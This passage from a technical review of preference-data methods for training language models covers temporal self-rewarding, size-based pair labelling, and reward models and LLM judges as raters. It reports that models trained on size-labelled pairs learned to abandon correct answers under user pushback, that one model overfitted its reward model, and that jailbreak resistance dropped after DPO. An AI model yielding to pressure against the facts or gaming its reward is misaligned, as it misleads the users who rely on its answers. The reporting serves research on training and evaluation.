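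Longer answers account for part of the gain. The table gives win rates after the last round, with length-corrected rates in brackets.

| Model | Self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.4% (3.4%) | 8.2% (3.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% (19.9%) | 29.4% (27.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.9% (35.6%) | 33.7% (38.7%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.1% (21.5%) | 35.9% (34.0%) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% (25.5%) | 35.2% (30.6%) |

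The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still improved clearly after the correction. The smallest model's advantage disappeared, and the largest model's was about three points.

### The past model matters more

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested the method without the future model. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are easiest to compare by the number of DPO runs:

| DPO runs | Self-rewarding | Past model only | Past and future models |
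|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | – |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | – |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | 29.4% |

The past model accounts for almost all of the improvement. It made little difference in the first round, as expected, because the current model is still the initial model. Using the future model gave no clear improvement for the same number of training runs, but it achieved the same win rate with half as many prompts, which could help a developer who has few prompts.

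The model being trained produces all the labels in these experiments, and the benchmark uses an LLM judge. To test whether self-judging explained the temporal method's advantage, the researchers repeated the training with the 13-billion-parameter version of AutoJ, a separate judging model. The temporal method finished at 35.4 percent and ordinary self-rewarding at 28.9 percent. With length correction, the temporal method reached 26.6 percent after its first round but fell to 19.9 percent after the second, almost the same as the 19.6 percent for ordinary self-rewarding. The second round apparently increased the length of the model's answers more than their quality.

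The differences are small on tests with known answers, which don't rely on the LLM judge. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 53.0 percent after SFT to 55.0 percent with self-rewarding and 56.3 percent with the temporal method. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the scores were 22.0, 23.8 and 26.2 percent, so the temporal method solved four more of the 164 problems than self-rewarding.

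Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if ordinary self-rewarding did not improve the model at all. The future model's responses would then be no better than the current model's, and the current model would still resemble the initial one.

### When old responses are too easy to reject

A wide quality gap makes the label more reliable but can also make the pair less useful, because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model can reach a margin of 3 by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 30, without making the chosen response any more probable. For a response of 100 tokens, each token's probability has to fall by only 26 percent on average. At that margin, the pair's weight, $1-\sigma(m)$, is 0.05, about a tenth of its value at the start of the round.

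Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that responses from the initial model keep the margin large and therefore the gradient strong. But in their own formula, a larger margin reduces the weight on a pair, which contradicts the claim about the gradient. Old responses help by keeping the terms in the gradient's bracket from cancelling, and only until the model has learned to tell the two sides apart.

Like other off-policy data, old responses may also contain mistakes that the model no longer makes, such as the invented percentages about commuters. The temporal method takes the lowest-scoring response of all, which favours the most obvious failure over the most instructive one.

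The experiments don't show when this point arrives. With only the past model, the win rate rose by 8.1 points in the second round, 7.5 in the third and 1.9 in the fourth. The slowdown could mean that the initial model's responses had become too easy, but ordinary self-rewarding also gained less in later rounds. One test would be to replace the initial model with a more recent one after a few rounds, much as team-based self-play drops its oldest version.

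### When the newer version is worse

Additional training can also make a model worse. In one baseline, Wang, Wang and colleagues repeatedly ran SFT on the model's own highest-scoring responses. Its win rate rose from 6.0 to 7.3 percent in two rounds, then fell to 5.6 percent by the fourth. Pairs that took their chosen responses from the last version would have trained the model to prefer the responses of a worse model.

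A rater that helped cause such a decline can miss it. Nie and colleagues' twelfth version beat the previous one in 70.7 percent of their reward model's comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testers. In a week-long test with real users, the share who engaged with the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use among those who did fell by 2.9 percent. The developers had set out to improve engagement, which is not the same as quality. They concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model, and now aim for a win rate of about 60 percent and treat anything above 65 percent as a warning.

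Temporal Self-Rewarding is partly protected against a bad future model, because that model's response must score higher than the current model's best one. However, the future model has just been trained on the current model's judgements, so it may produce responses that the current model overrates. RRHF had a similar problem over repeated rounds, when invented praise raised the scores of later candidates.

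Developers can check a version before using it as a source of chosen responses. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the latest checkpoint isn't always the best and describes several ways to select one. One method stops training after several consecutive declines on separate tests and keeps the best checkpoint. Another ranks checkpoints by their average reward on difficult examples over a short stretch of training. This needs no extra runs of the model but depends on the reward being accurate.

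## Can pairing a larger model with a smaller one replace ranking?

Within one family of language models, the larger ones usually give better answers. A developer can therefore label preference pairs without comparing responses, by having a larger and a smaller model answer every prompt and marking the larger model's response as chosen. In the best-known test, a model trained on pairs labelled this way did as well as one trained on pairs ranked by GPT-4o. Later tests with other models gave weaker results, and the trained models also learned unwanted traits that distinguished the larger model's responses from the smaller one's.

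### An early version of the rule

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) presents ALMoST, a method that assumes a response is better if it comes from a larger model, or from a model with more or better example answers in its prompt. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes such assumptions as heuristic rules that summarize human preferences.

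The ALMoST researchers checked the rule by having GPT-4 compare responses from each combination of model and prompt with Alpaca-7B's. The win rate rose with every increase in model size, most sharply between 13 and 30 billion parameters, while extra examples in the prompt helped only a little. However, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with a well-designed prompt and three examples outperformed a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA with an ordinary prompt and five examples. So size is a useful guide only when both models get the same kind of prompt.

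### Tülu 3 without its judge

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested the rule against the much more expensive recipe used for Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3. Tülu 3's developers, who published their data and methods, created preference data by having a pool of strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answer about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o then scored the responses, which cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response was used as the chosen one and a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs improved Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT.

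Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model but dropped the strong models and the judge. In their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. When a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, generating the data took about 6 percent of the original computation. Each dataset had 264,806 pairs after the researchers removed duplicate prompts.

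| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. A lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that pairing a larger model with a smaller one gives better data, but these pairs clearly did about as well. Their chosen responses were worse in absolute terms, with an average GPT-4o score of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the chosen responses in the original data.

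Tülu ended up almost six points above the model that wrote its chosen responses. This result is less surprising on some benchmarks than others, because the two models started with very different strengths.

| Benchmark | Tülu before | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B | Tülu after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.2 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 44.2 | 78.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 7.2 | 36.1 |
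| DROP (reading and reasoning) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 14.1 | 62.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 83.0 | 84.4 |

On MATH, Qwen 3B was twice as accurate as Tülu, so Tülu could have improved there just by imitating a better model. IFEval is better evidence for learning from the difference, since Tülu was already ahead of Qwen 3B and still gained 7.3 points. On HumanEval, Tülu got slightly worse despite having a better model to learn from.

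To measure the effect of not using a judge, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. Its labels matched the size rule on 80.5 percent of the pairs and differed on roughly 52,000. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size rule. The difference came mainly from AlpacaEval 2, probably because GPT-4o tends to rate long responses higher and this benchmark corrects for length. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the one trained with the size rule.

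The result also held for a second starting model and a second training method. OLMo-2-7B-SFT, an openly released model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the Qwen pairs and to 54.8 with its own judge-ranked data. Tülu reached 62.4 when trained with SimPO instead of DPO. SimPO is a related method that needs no reference model.

### Learning from the difference

Geng and colleagues' explanation, which they call the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if it could already write something better than both.

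They first tested it on a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 such headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, as expected from imitation. DPO on the same three-heading answers, with two-heading answers as the rejected ones, taught it that more headings are better. None of the rejected answers had too many headings, so the model learned no limit and turned nearly every word into a heading. Going beyond the chosen response helps with accuracy, where more is always better, but is harmful for features like headings or length.

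A second test, of general quality, used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the rejected ones. Although the chosen responses were no better than what the model already wrote, DPO raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same chosen responses lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with reversed labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels shows that it depended on which responses the researchers marked as chosen.

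The gap between DPO and SFT was wider for older data. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback every response from a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. Old preference pairs may therefore be more useful than their weak responses suggest, provided that developers train on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

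### Why two weak teachers can point towards the truth

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution. The correct label is 1 if the weighted sum $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle$ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A classifier with other weights $\theta$ makes more mistakes the further $\theta$ points away from $\theta^*$:

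$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle between } \theta \text{ and } \theta^*}{180^\circ}$$

A student classifier $\theta_0$ learns from two teachers. The better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label for each input, and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected one. Training makes the chosen label more probable and the rejected one less probable. If the teachers agree, the two effects cancel exactly, so only disagreements matter. With teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the better one is right in 61 percent of disagreements. On average, training then moves the student's weights in the direction

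$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles that the first teacher, the second teacher and the student make with $\theta^*$. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both are. For the teachers above, it is $0.588 - 0.309 = 0.279$.

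The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes and can do harm. Let $s_\perp$ and $v_\perp$ be the parts of the student's normalized weights and of $v$ that are at right angles to the truth. Training helps if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle s_\perp, v_\perp\rangle > 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, and it shrinks as the student improves because a better student has less to gain. The second term is a problem when the difference between the teachers reinforces mistakes the student already makes. This term is usually small, since two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. For an 80 percent accurate student and the two teachers above, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90 percent of randomly chosen teacher pairs to help.

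The proof also requires a small learning rate, batches that grow with the number of dimensions, and a suitable stopping point. The stopping point matters a great deal. If the student's mistakes and those of both teachers are all at right angles to one another, moving along $v$ can raise the student's accuracy from 80 to only about 80.2 percent, and going a little more than twice as far leaves it below 80. If the teachers make the same kind of mistake, most of it cancels out in $v$, and the student could reach about 87 percent. This is a reason to take both teachers from one family, since they may share many faults.

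The theorem shows that learning from two weak teachers is possible, but it gives little indication of how large the gain will be for a language model. Its loss lacks DPO's sigmoid and reference model, and real models don't differ in random directions. For example, one may use more bullet points or longer explanations than the other throughout the dataset.

### How far apart should the models be?

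To study the effect of the quality gap between paired models, Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They estimated each model's quality by having GPT-4o score 10,000 of its responses from 1 to 5, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair's dataset. Tülu's performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same pattern, which helps explain why weak pairs could match that data.

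The quality of the chosen responses mattered less. When Qwen 1.5B wrote them, Tülu gained less than expected from the gap, probably because Qwen 1.5B was much weaker than Tülu. Once the chosen model was about as good as Tülu, using a better one added little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues instead that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO, because a model is unlikely to write much better answers than the ones it learns to prefer. The Qwen results support that view only when the chosen model is much weaker than the model being trained.

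Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was discouraging good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own. A developer using a very large model for the chosen responses should therefore pair it with a much smaller one.

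For reasoning problems, a wider gap between the two models may help beyond the point where Geng and colleagues saw no further gain. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of worked solutions to math problems. Training it to prefer s1-7B's solutions to s1-3B's, without checking any answers, worked about as well as training it to prefer correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions to incorrect ones. SFT on the s1-7B solutions alone made Nemotron-8B worse.

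The researchers then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used increasingly strong models for the chosen solutions. When the chosen solutions came from the strongest model, Nemotron-49B, an LLM judge rated their logical flow between steps 2.08 points higher than that of the rejected solutions on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.96 points higher for s1-7B. Mathematics scores hardly changed as the gap grew, but science and programming scores kept rising. These gaps are not directly comparable with the 0.55 gap for Tülu, because the judge and the criterion differ.

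Lee and colleagues also tested whether the chosen solution needs a correct answer. They took all solutions from Nemotron-4B and trained on every combination of right and wrong answers. Math accuracy rose from about 71.1 percent to between 71.9 and 73.0 percent, improving even when wrong answers were chosen over right ones. They conclude that much of the signal is in the quality of the reasoning. But solutions with wrong answers should on average contain worse reasoning too, so a quality gap alone doesn't easily explain why choosing them over right ones helped. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on such solutions whatever their labels.

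### Use in SmolLM3 and Olmo 3

At least two open models have used pairs labelled by size. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer directly or reason at length first. The Tülu 3 preference data covered only direct answers, so the developers generated pairs for the reasoning mode, taking the chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. They trained on both sets with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that they found more stable. Scores rose in mathematics, science, programming, chat and several languages, but Hugging Face gives no separate result for the pairs labelled by size.

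Olmo 3, a newer model family from the Allen Institute for AI, used the same two Qwen models on a larger scale. According to Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the DPO data for its 7-billion-parameter model had three parts:

- 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B chosen over Qwen3-0.6B
- 125,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4.1, with responses from a pool of 23 models
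- 10,000 pairs for conversations with several turns

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that each of the two large parts improved different skills and that combining them worked best. The developers had first tried updating their older judge-ranked data with responses from better models, which brought no improvement. Results improved once they also made sure that the rejected responses were clearly worse. Olmo 3 therefore used the size rule to supplement the judge rather than replace it.

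Both projects also made the method more expensive by using Qwen3-32B, which is several times larger than either model being trained. The developers trusted this difference in size enough to skip ranking on a large part of their data, but these cases don't test whether a model can learn from responses no better than its own.

### When one pair of models is not enough

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) obtained much weaker results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They started with the prompts and judge-ranked pairs that OLMo 2's developers had used for a 1-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they generated new responses with a larger and a smaller model from the same family and marked the larger model's response as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

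The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the judge-ranked data. With the pairs labelled by model size, it lost 0.14 points on average over the five datasets. Four other models improved slightly with these pairs, but always less than with the judge-ranked data. The table gives the change in the average of seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Model being trained | Many models, ranked by a judge | One larger and one smaller model (average of five pairs) | Nine models, no judge |
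|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Curci and colleagues blame shortcuts that identify the model that wrote a response. If one model writes every chosen response and another every rejected one, DPO can lower its loss by learning any habit that distinguishes them. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the two models' responses that have some feature, such as bold text. Someone who knew only whether each response had this feature, and guessed when there was no difference, would identify the chosen one with probability

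$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If 80 percent of the larger model's responses contain bold text and only 30 percent of the smaller model's do, guessing the label from bold text alone is right 75 percent of the time. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the difference is the same throughout the dataset. The difference may also not show up in the overall figures. The larger model may use more bold text in mathematics and less in conversation, so the totals are equal but bold text still predicts the label within each subject.

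Length was one obvious shortcut, since Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B in 82 percent of response pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs barely differed in length and still gave poor results, so the researchers looked at formatting. They trained a simple classifier on features such as bold text, numbered lists and mathematical symbols in answers to school mathematics problems. For one of the OLMo 2 pairs, the classifier scored a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one 83 percent of the time, and for another pair of models it did so every time.

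Training showed the same pattern. Models trained on pairs labelled by size learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately than those trained on judge-ranked pairs, but their benchmark scores improved less. High learning rates often made the models considerably worse, so the researchers had to search for lower ones. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because nobody repeated the training without the formatting differences.

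A more varied set of models should weaken such shortcuts, since no single style would always be on the chosen side. The last column of the table shows results with nine models, which the researchers sorted into three levels by benchmark score. The chosen response always came from the model at the higher level. Three of the four trained models did better than with single pairs, though most of the extra gain came from IFEval. Averaged over the other six benchmarks, two models did better and two did worse. Variety helped with following instructions, but it didn't replace a judge.

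These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose OLMo 2 model did equally well with both kinds of data. That model had 7 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, and its preference pairs came from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, a combination that Curci and colleagues didn't test. The rejected responses in those pairs were slightly longer on average, so the model could not easily have raised its scores just by learning to write longer responses. The new study also changed the responses and the labelling method at the same time. Labelling the Qwen 2.5 pairs with GPT-4o gave Tülu no advantage, so the problem with using a single pair of models is more likely the lack of variety in their responses, which a judge could only partly correct.

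### Unwanted differences carry over

A larger model can be better overall and still behave worse in some ways. Blank and colleagues studied how often models give up a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?". Qwen3-32B changed to a wrong answer 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

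Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model did so 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards. To find the cause, the researchers repeated the DPO stage with different parts of the data. Training on the pairs labelled by size alone gave a rate of 35 percent. When they reversed the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B wrote the chosen responses, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did.

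The form of the DPO loss suggests why. If model $C$ writes all the chosen responses and model $R$ all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}.$$

This is high for anything $C$ is more likely than $R$ to write, whether or not it is better. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained model's rate. Other differences between large and small models could contribute to that correlation, but the reversed labels are strong evidence that the direction of the comparison matters.

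Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples that produced this habit involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. An LLM judge also found slightly less agreement with users in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible barely changed the result, and 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so developers can't rely on filtering out a few bad examples. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar rates of giving in, or letting a judge select from a large pool.

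Tülu 3 showed the same contrast. Its original judge-ranked data had slightly reduced the habit, but new Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B responses to the same prompts more than doubled it. The work saved by labelling by size therefore has to be weighed against the work of testing for habits that general benchmarks don't measure.

Safety tests by Geng and colleagues gave less consistent results. Before DPO, Tülu resisted 90.1 percent of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers. The rate fell to 74.7 percent after DPO favoring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's, and the 3B model was itself easier to trick than the 1.5B. But favoring Llama 3.2 3B over 1B also lowered the rate, to 82.0 percent, even though the larger Llama was harder to trick. DPO on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1 percent, so the shared prompts may be partly responsible.

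### A reward model that recognizes its source

Knowing which model wrote a response can be useful even without assuming that one model is better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes POLAR, a way to pre-train a reward model on responses from many varied language models. The reward model learns to score responses higher when they are more consistent with those of a chosen target model. If the target usually replies warmly to the user with the presentation, another warm reply should score higher than a brisk one.

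This training needs no judgement of quality, because the source of each response is already known. The choice of target determines what counts as good. A developer can then use the reward model in reinforcement learning to make another model behave more like the target.

The researchers trained reward models with 1.8 to 7 billion parameters and found that performance improved predictably with scale. They report large improvements in Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and InternLM3 models trained with these rewards. Using many source models avoids the fixed contrast that caused problems for Curci and colleagues. But a response can resemble the target's in formatting as well as substance, so a high score alone doesn't show that the answer is right.

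## What can rank the candidates, and how does it compare with human judgement?

Labelling by model size needs no rater, but most preference datasets need something to rank the candidates. Where people are too expensive, developers use reward models, LLM judges, task metrics, executable checks, written rules or records of what users did. On narrow questions with written criteria, recent LLM judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with one another, but they agree less often on matters of taste. A program that tests the answer is usually more reliable than a model's judgement, but few prompts have answers that a program can test.

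| Rater | Output | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A number for each response | The preference pairs that train it | Qualities its training pairs didn't cover |
| LLM judge | A score or a choice, often with reasons | Usually up to a few cents per judgement | Errors it lacks the knowledge to notice |
| Task metric | A number, often from comparison with a reference answer | The reference answers | Good answers that differ from the reference |
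| Executable check | Pass or fail | Writing the tests | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Written rule | A winner or a tie | Designing the rule, and often labels from a judge | Cases its designers didn't foresee |
| User behaviour | Votes, upvotes or purchases | Running a service with many users | Why the user made that choice |

### Reward models

A reward model scores a response without generating text, so scoring usually takes much less compute than writing the response. The score comes without an explanation, so if the warm answer about the presentation gets 3.1 and the brisk one 2.4, the developer can't tell whether tone, accuracy or length made the difference.

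*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models and several LLM judges on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the rater must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing succeeds 25 percent of the time. The researchers used a different method for each subject to decide which responses were good. Two language models had to agree on factual accuracy, programs checked whether responses followed exact instructions, and the researchers verified every mathematics item by hand. The table shows some of the results, which predate the current generation of judges.

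| Rater | Type | Average | Facts | Exact instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Reward model | 84.1% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 79.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 76.5% | 82.7% | 41.9% | 74.9% | 89.5% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | Reward model | 76.5% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% | 96.4% |

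Following exact instructions was the hardest subject. The best reward model in the table chose a wrong response in a third of these cases, even though a line of code can perfectly check an instruction such as answering without the letter "u".

The benchmark predicts how well a reward model picks from a set of candidates. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write 16 responses to each test prompt, then had each of 113 reward models choose the best one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. Selecting the preferred response for a preference pair is a similar task, although the researchers didn't train a model on such pairs.

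Benchmark scores were a poorer guide to PPO training. PPO produced about equally good policies with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5, and some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they came from a different model lineage than the policy. Ivison and colleagues had seen something similar with the older RewardBench. Additional training data raised one reward model's score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with that reward model was slightly worse.

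Agreement with human preferences needs a separate test, because people also choose between answers that are both correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* measured this on PPE Preference, a collection of real human choices. GPT-4o matched 67.7 percent of them, the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM matched 64.2 percent, and the paper's own 8-billion-parameter model matched 77.3 percent.

These rates can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, even without any mistakes in the rater's favour. In the earlier calculation for Anthropic's HH data, two people agreed 63 percent of the time, but a perfect rater would match each person's label 75.5 percent of the time. Agreement far below 100 percent therefore doesn't necessarily mean the rater is bad.

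### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no preference pairs for training, and a developer can change its criteria by editing its instructions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which tested 21 judges, gives April 2026 list prices per million input tokens of $0.60 for Kimi K2.5, $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison as long as those in HelpSteer3 might have 2,000 tokens, including the judge's instructions. The input for 10,000 such comparisons would cost between $12 and $100, and the judge's output would cost extra. The same number of human-labelled pairs would cost $13,000 to $15,500 at the annotator pay quoted earlier.

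The percentage of matching labels can make a judge look better than it is. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. But the judge had marked every response as faithful, so it missed all three that the researchers considered inaccurate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

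$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A judge that always answers "faithful" would agree with these labels 97.1 percent of the time. Both $p_o$ and $p_e$ would be 0.971, so kappa would be 0.

Model judges do best on questions of fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators sorted answers from four models into three categories and agreed on 90 to 93 percent of them. The judge was slightly more lenient than the annotators with all four models, counting 1.4 percentage points more answers as complete on average.

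A detailed rubric also helps. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators decided whether a response showed a particular undesirable behaviour. They agreed with the judge in 86.7 percent of cases and with one another in 88.9 percent. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another on how severe a safety failure was, though with only 80 samples.

Design is more subjective, and model judges agreed less with people there. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 assessed work on user interfaces and often rated it too favorably, with a false positive rate of 43 percent. The newer GPT-5.5 agreed more closely with the annotators, but still less closely than experts agreed with one another.

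| What the judge assessed | Judge | Kappa with people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.82–0.88 | Not reported |
| Undesirable behaviour, with a rubric | Not named here | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Interface design | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Interface design | GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Choosing between two competent answers to an open question is more like judging a design than checking a fact, so the high agreement on facts and rubrics probably overstates how reliable the same judges would be on many preference pairs.

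More reasoning improves some judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on JudgeBench, which contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, so guessing is right half the time. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the better answer 74.8 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 86.2 percent at high effort. Its score rose from 83.3 to 100 percent on coding, where a judge can work out whether a program is right, but only from 63.0 to 67.5 percent on knowledge, where reasoning can't supply a fact that the judge never learned. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.6 percent on knowledge and 78.6 percent on coding.

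Examples of human judgements can also make judges more consistent with one another. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had four recent judges assess how well agents protect private information, and they often disagreed. When the judges were shown how people had rated another response to the same prompt, agreement rose between every pair. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels became more accurate, since all four judges saw the same human ratings and could have copied the same mistakes.

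### UltraFeedback and judge-ranked pools

UltraFeedback, released in 2023, set the pattern for datasets in which many models answer and one judge ranks the answers. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, describe it as 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by different models and rated by GPT-4. A common way to make preference pairs from it is to label the response with the highest overall score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected.

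GPT-4 rated instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a successor, keeps these four qualities and has a judge score each from 1 to 5. Two answers about the presentation might both get an overall score of 4, but if one gets 5, 4, 4 and 4 on the separate qualities and the other gets 4 on all of them, their averages are 4.25 and 4.00, so the first ranks higher. The average of four scores has 17 possible values, compared with five for a single score.

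Ivison and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO averaged 61.0 on their benchmarks when the preference pairs came from the averaged scores, compared with 60.3 when they came from GPT-4's overall score. The difference is small, but averaging required no extra ratings because the separate ones were already in the dataset.

Scoring responses one at a time also scales better than comparing them in pairs. Four responses need four scorings or six comparisons, while 64 responses need 64 scorings or 2,016 comparisons. However, a judge that scores responses separately may give two of them the same score even when a direct comparison would show a difference.

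### Adding rules to a judge's scores

Two projects from September 2026 combined a judge with written rules to build preference data without human labels. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models to reason and answer in Cantonese, which about 85 million people speak but relatively few write in formal contexts. They lacked the resources to collect human labels, so they used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge.

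They needed preference training to repair damage from SFT, after which their 8-billion-parameter model left its reasoning section empty in 64.5 percent of responses. The model wrote four candidates for each of 60,850 prompts. Gemini scored them, and a formula combined its scores with the language of the reasoning and the lengths of the reasoning and answer. The best eligible candidate became the chosen one and the worst of the others became the rejected one, under these rules:

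- The chosen response could not contain reasoning in another language.
- A response without reasoning could be chosen only if the judge gave it at least 3 overall.
- The chosen response had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one.
- The combined scores had to differ by at least 1.0.

About a fifth of the prompts passed, leaving 12,204 pairs. The procedure produced 14,679 pairs for the larger, 30-billion-parameter model.

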